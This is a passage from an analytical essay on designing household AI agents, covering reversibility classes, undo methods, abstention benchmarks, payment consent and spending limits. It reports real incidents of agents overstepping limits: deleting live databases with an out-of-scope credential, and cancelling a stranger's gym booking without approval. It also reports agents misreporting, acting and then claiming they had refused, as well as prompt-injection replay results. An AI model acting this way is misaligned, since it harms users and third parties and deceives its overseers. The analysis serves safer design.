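Crane wrote his post before Railway recovered the data. He announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Until then, PocketOS had been running on a three-month-old backup, as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports. On the Saturday after the deletion, before the data was recovered, drivers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. So the deletion did some irreversible harm even though the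 data wasn't lost.

### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this as a written confession, but the reply came after the event, like OpenClaw's apology to Yue, and is poor evidence of what led to the deletion. Logs can confirm parts of the reply, such as whether anyone had asked for a deletion, but not that the agent "guessed".

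The same caution applies to an earlier case that Fortune (2025) reported. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then told its user that it had panicked.

Such explanations can change within minutes. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor whose shopping agent ordered him 72 eggs. The agent first said it could find no reason for the order. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his list. When he pointed out that eggs weren't on the list, it said it had added them for no reason.

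### The design faults, in order

The PocketOS deletion needed several faults in a row.

1. The agent could read a file containing a live credential while it worked on a test task.
2. The credential allowed far more than changes to web domains.
3. The rules against destructive commands were text in the agent's instructions, so they worked only if the model followed them.
4. Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, although its dashboard for human users delayed the same deletion by 48 hours.
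5. The command also removed the backups, or at least made them look unavailable to the customer. Railway had separate disaster copies elsewhere.
6. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

Fixing any of the first five faults would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller. A narrower credential, as described earlier, would have been enough without changing the agent. Some of the faults were PocketOS's own, and Computing reports that many people online blamed the company for giving an agent access to critical data.

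The fourth fault predated the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee tells another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that the 48-hour window doesn't cover deletions through the API. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to cover deletions through the API and deletions of backups, a protection that doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

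### Five classes of action

An agent could be more careful with irreversible deletions if its software identified them beforehand. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a November preprint, sorts tool calls into five reversibility classes and suggests a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery is possible | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | None needed, because the call changes nothing | Act |
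| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there | Act, then tell the person |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Someone else must help, or the effort has no clear limit | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | None, as with disclosed information or data destroyed without a copy | Never act without explicit authorisation |

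R3 also covers changes to credentials, access and physical things. If a call has several effects, the hardest one to reverse determines its class. The software treats any call it doesn't recognise as R4.

A call counts as exactly restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever is acting can already write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version.

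The deletion of PocketOS's database failed the second condition. A copy existed, but only Railway could restore it, so in hindsight the deletion was R3. Railway had documented deletion through the API as permanent, so anyone relying on that documentation would have had to treat it as R4.

Software can sometimes move an action into R1 by saving the earlier state first. Waghmare and Sufi require confirmation of the saved copy before the call runs. If saving fails, the call returns to its original class. A saved copy can't lower the class of a disclosure, because people who have read a file still know what it said after it is restored. A copy of one file also doesn't cover payments or other changes that the same call triggers.

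The class also depends on the details of a call. The same database tool can read a row or delete a table, so the software checks the command as well as the tool's name. The software can still misclassify the action, because a command that looks like a simple query may run a function that changes something.

### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi gave draft labels to 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. They put about a fifth of the tools in R4, but that share doesn't measure how often agents use them.

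Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Of his ratings, 75 matched the draft labels, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. He co-wrote the paper, and for 139 of the tools he approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so this wasn't a normal test of agreement between two people. The disagreements mostly came from different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change or who could perform the recovery.

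The sample included all 31 tools with a draft label of restorable (R1), but the review placed only two tools in the whole sample in that class. Since R1 is the class in which an agent may change something without asking, developers should be cautious about trusting an R1 label that nobody has tested.

MCP already lets a tool's maker attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". When Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes, the resulting classes differed from the draft labels for 118 of 481 tools. The hints can't express R2, so they can't distinguish a booking with a small cancellation fee from a final one. For 61 tools, the choice of system changed whether the agent would have to ask.

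The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see which calls different rules would have paused for approval. Some runs contained planted instructions. The researchers could identify the action that carried out the attack in 29 of the successful cases.

| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
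| Ask only about severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes, with tracking of what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

All 11 extra actions came from a change in how the third rule treats web visits. Once the agent has read any data, the rule treats opening an unapproved web address as a possible leak, because the address can carry the data out. If the rule treats web visits as ordinary reading, the count goes back to 18. The result therefore supports watching for leaks more than it supports the five classes as a whole.

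The extra protection added only nine requests, about 0.5 per cent. But a pause stops an attack only if the person then refuses, and the testers in Anthropic's study mostly didn't refuse.

### Reading can have consequences too

Even reading can change things, as when opening a message sends a read receipt. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models detect when looking at something removes an option. In its puzzles, the model could read records and then travel back in time to change one event, but anything it had read became fixed. In one story, a photo shows whether a troupe's dragon head was left behind. A model that looks at the photo may no longer be able to go back and load the head onto the van.

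Four of the five models read the harmful record in 28 to 72 per cent of attempts. Three of those four played perfectly when reading it did no harm, so the puzzles weren't too hard for them. Adding a short reminder beside every record that reading it could rule out some changes cut the rate at which they read the harmful one to between 1 and 6 per cent.

Time travel is very different from email, and the study doesn't show how often agents make this mistake in practice. But adding a similar note to the few tools where reading has an effect would take little work.

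### Undoing a change without erasing later work

Suppose the household agent edits a shared holiday plan in the morning and gets the arrival time wrong. At lunch, the person's partner adds a restaurant booking to the plan. In the evening, the person notices the mistake and tells the agent to undo it. If the agent restores the copy it saved before its edit, it will remove the restaurant booking from the plan along with the wrong time.

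Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing such an edit, on four versions of a text file.

- **Restore the whole file.** This erased the later work every time.
- **Restore only if nobody has changed the file since.** This kept the later work but left the agent's mistake in place for someone to sort out.
- **Merge three versions.** The software compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, then removes only what the agent changed. This worked every time when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the software left the file alone.

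The same problem affects databases. If an agent creates a table by mistake and someone then adds rows to it, deleting the table returns the database to its earlier state but also deletes those rows. A test of an undo command should therefore check that later work survives, as well as that the mistake is gone.

Recovery can also depend on details an agent is unlikely to consider. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in a plain form, Chromium and Firefox restored the text when the tab was reopened, but Safari didn't. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a richer editor. If the household agent closes the person's tabs to tidy up, a half-written complaint could be recoverable in one browser but lost in another. The test set-ups also differed in other ways, so the browser may not be the only cause of the different results.

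### Finding the undo before acting

A label records a judgement that somebody made in advance. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) goes further and requires the software to find a specific way to undo each call before making it.

A person first writes down what reverses each tool's effects, and how completely. When the agent proposes a change, the software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a partial one scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. For a partial reversal the score is

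φ = *w*(1 − *ℓ*),

where *w* is the author's confidence in the entry and *ℓ* is the weight of the loss that remains, such as a cancellation fee. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the software refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. To take invented numbers, full confidence and a loss weight of 0.1 give 0.9, so the booking goes ahead. A loss weight of 0.3 gives 0.7, so it doesn't.

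Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points out of 1, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. Five of the six models scored lower on shop tasks. These scores measure how well the agents did their tasks, not how much harm the refusals prevented.

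The losses are understandable, because POLAR's main version refuses an action without considering how much the person wants it. If someone knowingly asks for a non-refundable ticket, a score of 0 is correct but a refusal is unhelpful. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks for confirmation, but report no comparable results for it.

Scoring by the weakest step also gives ten bookings that each carry a small fee the same score as one, although the person pays ten fees. The undo sequence is only a prediction that the software doesn't run, so it could be wrong if an airline has changed its refund policy.

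### What better planning can't fix

For Railway, changing the tool would be a more helpful response to the PocketOS incident than asking for a more careful model. Zhai and colleagues explain why in *Revisable by Design*.

How easily an agent can accommodate a person who changes their mind partway through a task depends on what it has already done. If it has only read things, it has nothing to undo. If it has taken a reversible action, it reverses it. If it can only compensate for the action, somebody bears the burden of the compensation. If the action is irreversible and conflicts with the new request, the agent can't fully satisfy that request. Once the action has happened, improving the planner, the prompt or the model can't make the change easier to accommodate.

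The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it covers only costs after the action. A better planner can still avoid an unnecessary payment or put it off, and Zhai and colleagues recommend leaving irreversible steps until late. They also recommend making tools reversible by default and adding ways to compensate, such as a cancellation command, but only the company that runs a tool can make those changes.

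Planning affects how much good work an agent discards when a request changes. Zhai and colleagues propose that the agent find the earliest step that conflicts with the new request, keep everything before it, and compensate only where necessary from that step on. In one simulated task, a user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue, and the agent kept eight steps, compensated for one and replanned the rest.

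In 144 runs of each method with DeepSeek-V3, this approach produced work about as good as starting over (3.07 against 3.17 out of 5) and discarded far fewer completed steps (an average of 0.8 against 11.4). An agent that knew about the change from the start scored 3.79, so neither method fully made up for learning of it late. The tools were simulated, and a real venue might refuse to cancel.

### Do models know when not to act?

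Labels and undo commands matter less if an agent reliably stops when it should. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models do this, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was fine to carry out. The other differed in one respect, which gave the agent a reason to refuse or ask a question, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

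The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5 per cent of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same. On average, models correctly handled 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should do but only 59.1 per cent of those they should decline. They did worst when records conflicted and best when they lacked a necessary tool.

Models were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5 per cent of those tasks, compared with 61.8 per cent of tasks that only asked for information. In 74 per cent of the failures where the problem came up partway through a task, the agent had already seen the problem in a tool's output.

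In 115 runs, or 2.6 per cent of those where it should not have acted, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had refused or needed to check first. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in about one in ten tasks that involved a change. In a travel task, seven models cancelled the user's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

A person who reads "I haven't gone ahead, because the instructions conflict" will reasonably assume they still have their old seat. The agent's app should therefore take its summary of what happened from the airline's confirmation or the log of tool calls, and show it separately from the agent's message. If the airline allows both bookings for a few minutes, the household agent should also reserve the new seat before it cancels the old one, so that a failed rebooking leaves the person no worse off.

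Language models wrote the tasks and the simulated environments, although three human reviewers each judged at least 94 per cent of a sample to be well designed. Each model attempted each task once. Developers have since released newer models, and those that Zhao and colleagues tested on the Sophia Silva problem were much better at stopping to ask. But while newer Claude and Gemini models had become better at holding back, the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families had become better at completing tasks and worse at declining them.

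### Purchases: a record is not a refund

Most purchases are only partly reversible. A shop may take back a kettle but charge for postage, which makes buying it an R2 action. That label is valid only if the agent knows the refund terms before it pays. If it learns afterwards that the sale was final, it has misclassified the purchase.

Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The shop has a record of a valid order, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment company has a record of the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

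Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) fills part of this gap by tying a signed record of consent to each transaction. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two linked records, one for the purchase and one for the payment. The person either approves the final basket or, if they won't be present, signs limits within which the agent may buy. The shop must check the basket against those limits with ordinary software, not a language model. A shop that followed the protocol would reject the shirt order unless the agent had a signed record covering it.

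The protocol itself doesn't refund purchases. Its specification doesn't cover how to resolve disputes, how long companies must keep the records, or how people can retrieve them. AP2's first version let the record of a purchase include the conditions for a refund, which is useful evidence, but the refund still has to come from the shop.

Good records can even count against the person. If they had signed a $150 grocery limit and the agent had bought the 72 eggs within it, the records would show an authorised purchase that nobody wanted. The investor in the real case had checked out the basket himself, so signing the final basket might not have helped him either.

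Some companies have started to offer compensation separately. In April, American Express announced protection against mistaken purchases by AI agents (Fortune, 2026). The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limit the protection to US cards and to agents registered with the company. American Express must also have received the purchase intent that the cardholder authenticated. Purchases by an agent that someone runs at home would probably not be covered.

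A more general proposal, ARS, would set standard rules for locking funds, filing claims and paying people back when an agent fails. According to Fortune (2026), its designers think the hard part will be estimating how often agents go wrong, which insurers would need to know.

### Six actions of the household agent

The table applies the five classes to the household agent. The third column gives the fact that determines each action's class. The agent should check that fact before it acts.

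| Action | Class | What it depends on | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads Thursday's calendar | R0 | Reading it notifies nobody | Go ahead |
| Moves 212 adverts to the trash | R1 for 30 days, then R4 | The agent's credential lets it move them back | Ask once for the whole batch, because the person has told it to ask before deleting |
| Books a $184 flight with a $40 cancellation fee | R2 | The airline's terms, and whether the deadline to cancel has passed | Book within an agreed budget, or ask |
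| Cancels the old home insurance | R3 | The insurer would have to agree to reinstate it | Start the new policy first, then ask |
| Texts the plumber where the spare key is | R4 | Nobody can make the reader forget it | Confirm the recipient and ask |
| Permanently deletes the only copy of some photographs | R4, or R1 with a backup | Someone has tested the backup, and the person can restore it alone | Make and check the backup, then ask |

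An action's class can't override the person's instructions. Both the adverts and the photographs may be restorable after deletion, and the suggested policy for R1 would let the agent act first and tell the person later. But this person has asked the agent to check before deleting anything.

The classes also don't measure how much a loss matters. Texting the plumber "Friday at ten is fine" is R4 as well, because the message can't be taken back once he has read it. If the agent asked for approval of every such message, the person would soon approve the one about the spare key without reading it. The person could instead authorise routine replies to tradespeople in advance and be asked only about messages that mention an address, a key or a code.

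For all other actions, the class can determine which loss to use in the previous section's asking rule. Suppose again that there is a 2 per cent chance of a misunderstanding, that the person would catch it if asked, and that an interruption costs them $1. If the flight is non-refundable, asking saves an average of 0.02 × $184 = $3.68, so the agent should ask. If the person could cancel for the $40 fee and would notice the mistake in time, asking saves an average of 80 cents, so the agent can book without asking.

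## Where the requirements conflict

An agent can break one requirement by meeting another. The household agent could face any of the five conflicts below, and for several of them the best remedy is for the person to decide in advance how to resolve them.

### A safety check that the provider controls

In Anthropic's study, an automated check caught 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while people caught under 14 per cent, so proportionality favours the automated check. Non-domination counts against it, because the provider writes the check and can change it. The provider could use the same power that blocks a reckless deletion to stop someone from moving their mail to a rival service.

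Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a check whose rules are written as ordinary sentences. Hard blocks, such as the one on leaking private data, apply whatever the user intends. Soft blocks cover destructive actions, and a user can lift one by adding a standing exception or by asking for that exact action, but a general request to tidy up isn't enough. Users can print the built-in rules, add to them or replace them. They can also review what the check has blocked and let the agent retry.

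Users can overrule the check. Anthropic says they can carry out a hard-blocked action by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves. They can also set stricter rules, which ordinary software applies before the check. One kind of rule always brings up a prompt in auto mode, and another blocks an action in every mode.

On these terms the check is much like the friend who holds the key to the drinks cabinet on the drinker's own conditions, except that Anthropic keeps some control over how it works. Users who keep the built-in rules get any changes Anthropic makes to them in later releases, while users who replace the rules miss the improvements. Anthropic can also retrain the model that interprets the rules.

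Few people would edit a settings file to manage their household agent, so its app could explain a block in a sentence ("I didn't send this because it contains your passport number") and offer a "send anyway" button outside the chat, where a planted instruction can't trigger it. The provider could keep a few blocks that nobody can lift through the agent, as long as the person can still take the blocked action by hand. The provider should announce new blocks before they take effect.

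### A choice the person may regret

Just after a break-up, a person might tell their agent at midnight to permanently delete every photograph of their former partner. Proportionality doesn't seem to forbid this, because its three questions concern losses that the agent causes while pursuing another goal, and here the loss is what the person asked for. An agent that could refuse without the person being able to override it would be interfering for the person's own good, which Simpson explains is still domination on Pettit's account.

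Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, points out that we expect people to stop a drunk friend from giving all their money away or quitting their job. He thinks decisions people make when half asleep, elated, furious or infatuated raise similar doubts. He also admits that he is biased because he writes only when he is awake, so nobody represents the self that would rather stay in bed. A designer who writes rules during office hours for decisions people make at midnight has the same bias.

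The agent may have better evidence than a friend would. Lang discusses Queloz's worry that an AI adviser could tell someone they "felt differently on these 132 prior occasions" and call their present view an outlier. Lang replies that such evidence should be hard to resist, as it would be if it came from thirty close friends and relatives. That is a good reason to show the person the evidence, but not to refuse to act on their present view, because a real change of mind also looks like an outlier at first.

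When an instruction is vague, it is harder to separate the person's choice from the agent's action. If someone says "get rid of everything that reminds me of her" about their partner, the agent might delete a holiday album that also has the last pictures of the person's father. The person chose to lose the photographs of their partner, but including the album was the agent's decision. Claude Code's test for soft blocks, whether the user described the exact action, would work well here. The choice also isn't fully the person's if the agent wrongly told them that a backup existed.

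The agent should therefore say once what will be lost, offer to hide the photographs for 30 days instead, and delete them if the person still wants that. It should impose a longer delay only if the person arranged one earlier. But Schelling notes that when a decision threatens someone's life, the law favors the self that wants to live. A designer has good reason to do the same.

### People who can't do the task themselves

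Several ways of protecting a person's judgement, such as having them write the first draft or practise without the agent, assume that they could do the task with some effort. Someone who types with an eye-tracker, or whose illness leaves them an hour of energy a day for paperwork, may have delegated the task because they can't. A provider that makes them try first is using their dependence to impose a lesson they didn't ask for, which conflicts with non-domination.

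Delegation may also bring the largest gains to people who face the most obstacles. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, suggest that publicly available agents could fill in forms and pursue entitlements, easing administrative burdens that fall hardest on people with low incomes. They add that two people with identical agents can get different results because one has better equipment or digital skills. A series of questions that suits a confident user may be too difficult for someone else.

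There is still a case for asking the person to decide. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing in the Gulf Times, argues that making decisions and thinking about their outcomes affirms people's sense of agency and purpose. This applies to disabled people as much as to anyone, and perhaps more to those used to others deciding for them. Someone who needs help with a housing form should still be able to choose where to live.

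Designers can't simply cut the number of prompts for someone who finds them exhausting, because that person may also find mistakes exhausting to fix. In the earlier example of the asking rule, a 2 per cent risk of a mistake on a non-refundable $184 flight meant that asking saved an average of $3.68. That justifies a question if the person values the effort of answering at $1, but not if they value it at $5. If sorting out a wrong booking would also take effort they value at $150, asking saves 0.02 × $334 = $6.68, which justifies the question even at $5. Both effort values have to come from the person.

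A designer could separate questions about aims from exercises that maintain skills, and leave the exercises off unless the person wants them. The agent could save its questions for a time the person picks and accept a spoken word or a single tap as an answer. The person might also let a trusted friend approve routine bookings and keep the right to withdraw that permission. Nobody should have to disclose a disability to get these settings.

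### Orders to ignore later orders

On Sunday a person tells their agent not to let them spend more than $150 a day on clothes, whatever they say later. Around midnight on Wednesday, they tell it to forget the limit. Respecting their judgement seems to mean following Sunday's order, since they gave it after some thought. But non-domination seems to require that they can overrule the agent whenever they like.

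In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew should know which Ulysses to trust. According to Schelling, the philosopher Jon Elster's answer is to look for the self that plans ahead. Here that is the person on Sunday, who made arrangements for Wednesday, since by Wednesday they were thinking only about the coat.

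Schelling isn't convinced that only one of the selves is authentic. If both are, choosing between them is more like dividing something fairly between two people. He also lists practical dangers:

- The wrong self may act first and protect a bad habit.
- The facts may change, as when someone who has sworn off smoking learns that they are terminally ill and may as well smoke.
- An emergency may require the very thing that the person has ruled out.
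- Other people may demand the promise. This is the objection that appeals to Schelling most. A lender or a spouse, for example, could insist that someone lock their card.

Courts enforce many promises to other people but not promises to oneself. Schelling sees this as a gap in the law, though he recommends only tentative experiments to fill it.

The problem is harder when a person's values change over time. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent (*Parfit and the Russians*). He makes her promise to refuse if his ideals fade. When they do, he asks her to release him. In Futility Closet's retelling, *Persons and Promises* (2016), she concludes that the man who could release her no longer exists.

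An agent with a perfect record of someone's old ideals could easily end up in the wife's position. But Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argues that a person's earlier and later selves are linked by degrees, and that weak links can make past commitments less binding. On that view, a limit set on Sunday still binds the person strongly on Wednesday, but a pledge from twenty years ago binds them much less. Any such limit should therefore expire unless the person renews it.

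According to *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), people who know they will face temptation value ways to restrict their own later choices, while those who face uncertainty prefer to stay flexible. Someone shopping for clothes may face both temptation and uncertainty.

Some evidence suggests that binding people to their commitments works. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) describes a learning platform that admitted students only if they had a current booking to study. The scheme succeeded, whereas unenforced prompts to schedule work had failed in an earlier study. But the two studies took place in different settings and the new one wasn't randomised, so the comparison is only suggestive. *SwitchTube* (2026), which covers tools that limit people's use of apps, calls finding the right level of strictness a universal challenge for them.

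When a customer lowers their own limit, Britain's Gambling Commission requires the gambling company to apply the change immediately. An increase takes effect only after at least 24 hours, and only if the customer then confirms it. This would be a good model for the household agent's spending limit. Since the person chose the delay and can still lift the limit, the arrangement doesn't dominate them.

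If a person locks a spending limit on their agent, their bank or another custodian should enforce it, because someone might talk the agent out of it. The lock should cover only spending, so the person can always stop the agent or revoke its access. The person could name a friend who can lift the lock in an emergency. To make coercion harder, the app shouldn't issue certificates proving to outsiders that a lock is on.

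A spending limit also gives an agent no guidance on how to spend the money below it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested shopping agents that had a stated limit. Under permissive instructions, the agents went ahead with 91 to 99 per cent of purchases, and this rate did not reliably fall as the price rose from 12 to 90 per cent of the limit. With a $150 limit, such an agent would be about as likely to buy a $135 shirt as an $18 one.

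### Serving one person at others' expense

In August 2026, Australian media reported that a man called Andrew had asked his OpenClaw agent to book gym classes. The agent found a flaw that let it book much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked if it could move him to the top. In its reply, quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the agent said that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had "tested" this on the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, notes that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved the test and that the agent couldn't reverse it.

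The stranger lost a place to an agent that was trying to help its own principal. The four requirements, as stated so far, protect only the principal. Republican theory is broader. Simpson explains that on Pettit's account the state must protect each individual from other people's private power, and the citizens together must keep the state's power in check. Anyone who knew about the flaw could remove the stranger from the list at will, whether or not they ever did. The gym should have fixed the flaw, and no user's agent should have exploited it.

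An agent can be loyal to one person while protecting everyone else, despite the objection that these requirements conflict. Human agents already do this. A lawyer, for instance, argues only for the client but may not alter the court's diary to get an earlier hearing. The household agent can likewise be fully loyal within what its principal is entitled to do, which may be less than what a badly built website allows. For example, it could join a waiting list as soon as the list opens, but it couldn't cancel someone else's place.

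Designers can test this with a mock booking site that lets anyone cancel anything. They can also require human review when an action affects others, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the automated check for all his own coding but reviews comments on other teams' work himself before they are sent. But review protects others only if the reviewer is conscientious. Andrew asked to jump the queue, and another user might have approved the cancellation, so a firm block on changing strangers' bookings would protect people better.

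#### Hard bargaining and unequal agents

Bargaining is harder to regulate because every step may be legal. In the Gulf Times, Acemoglu worries more about agents that companies have trained never to compromise. A seller with no other buyer might have to accept such an agent's lowest offer. Giving everyone one of these agents wouldn't help, he argues, because each negotiation would become a game of chicken in which neither side backs down. Refusing to raise an offer isn't domination when the seller can easily go elsewhere, but it comes much closer when they can't.

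Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a clear benefit from using a better model but little from aggressive instructions. Agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, who couldn't intervene once trading began. In two of the four runs, people were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the seller's asking price.

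People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the results may not carry over to a market where companies bargain with strangers.

Sharp and colleagues call such differences agentic inequality, which covers whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. They think widely available agents could also reduce inequality, for instance by comparing prices and spotting deceptive sales practices for people who lack the time to do so themselves. A single designer can't do much about the gap, since weakening the household agent would only cost its principal money. A marketplace could do more by offering both sides the same model, allowing only one agent per person in a queue, and bringing in a mediator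 when talks stall.

### An audit of the household agent

*Project Deal* also shows why an audit shouldn't rely on satisfaction ratings. The tests below count what the agent does. Their results are invented and their pass marks are illustrative. A real tester would set the pass marks according to what the agent could damage.

| Requirement | Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-domination | While the agent is working, revoke its access directly at the bank and the mail service, 20 times | Neither service accepts a new request from it more than a minute later, in any trial | No late requests accepted: pass |
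| Judgement | Give it 20 errands that leave an aim open and 20 that don't | It asks about the aim before acting in at least 18 of the first set, and asks needlessly in at most 2 of the second | 18 and 1: pass |
| No manipulation | Collect 300 replies, changing the person's reasons between paired runs | No reply uses guilt, flattery, false urgency or a deliberate omission to steer the person | 2 manipulative replies: fail |
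| Proportionality | Give it 50 errands that it could do in a recoverable or an irreversible way at similar cost | It picks the recoverable way at least 48 times, and never causes an avoidable permanent loss above $100, by acting or by waiting, that the person didn't choose | 49 and none: pass |

This agent fails the audit because good results on the other three tests can't make up for manipulating the person. Its pass on judgement is also not very reliable, because an agent that asks about the aim only 80 per cent of the time would still score at least 18 out of 20 about one time in five. With 100 errands and a pass mark of 90, that agent would pass less than 1 per cent of the time.

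Sometimes an agent can meet one requirement only by violating another. Suppose the airline cancels the person's flight while they are in a two-hour meeting and can't answer. The 5 pm flight costs $184, has a $40 cancellation fee, and gets them home for dinner. The 9 pm flight costs $144. There is a 50 per cent chance that both will sell out before the meeting ends, in which case the person will need a $150 hotel room. Waiting costs an average of $75 in hotel charges, while booking the 5 pm flight risks only the $40 fee.

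If the agent books, it has decided without asking that dinner is worth the extra money, and it fails this errand in the judgement test. If it waits and the flights sell out, the person permanently loses $150, and it fails the proportionality test. The designer can avoid this conflict by having the agent ask when the person first books a trip, "If I can't reach you, may I risk up to $50 to hold a seat?" If the person says yes, the agent is carrying out their decision. Without that permission, booking is probably the less serious failure, because the person can still reverse the booking for $40 after the meeting.
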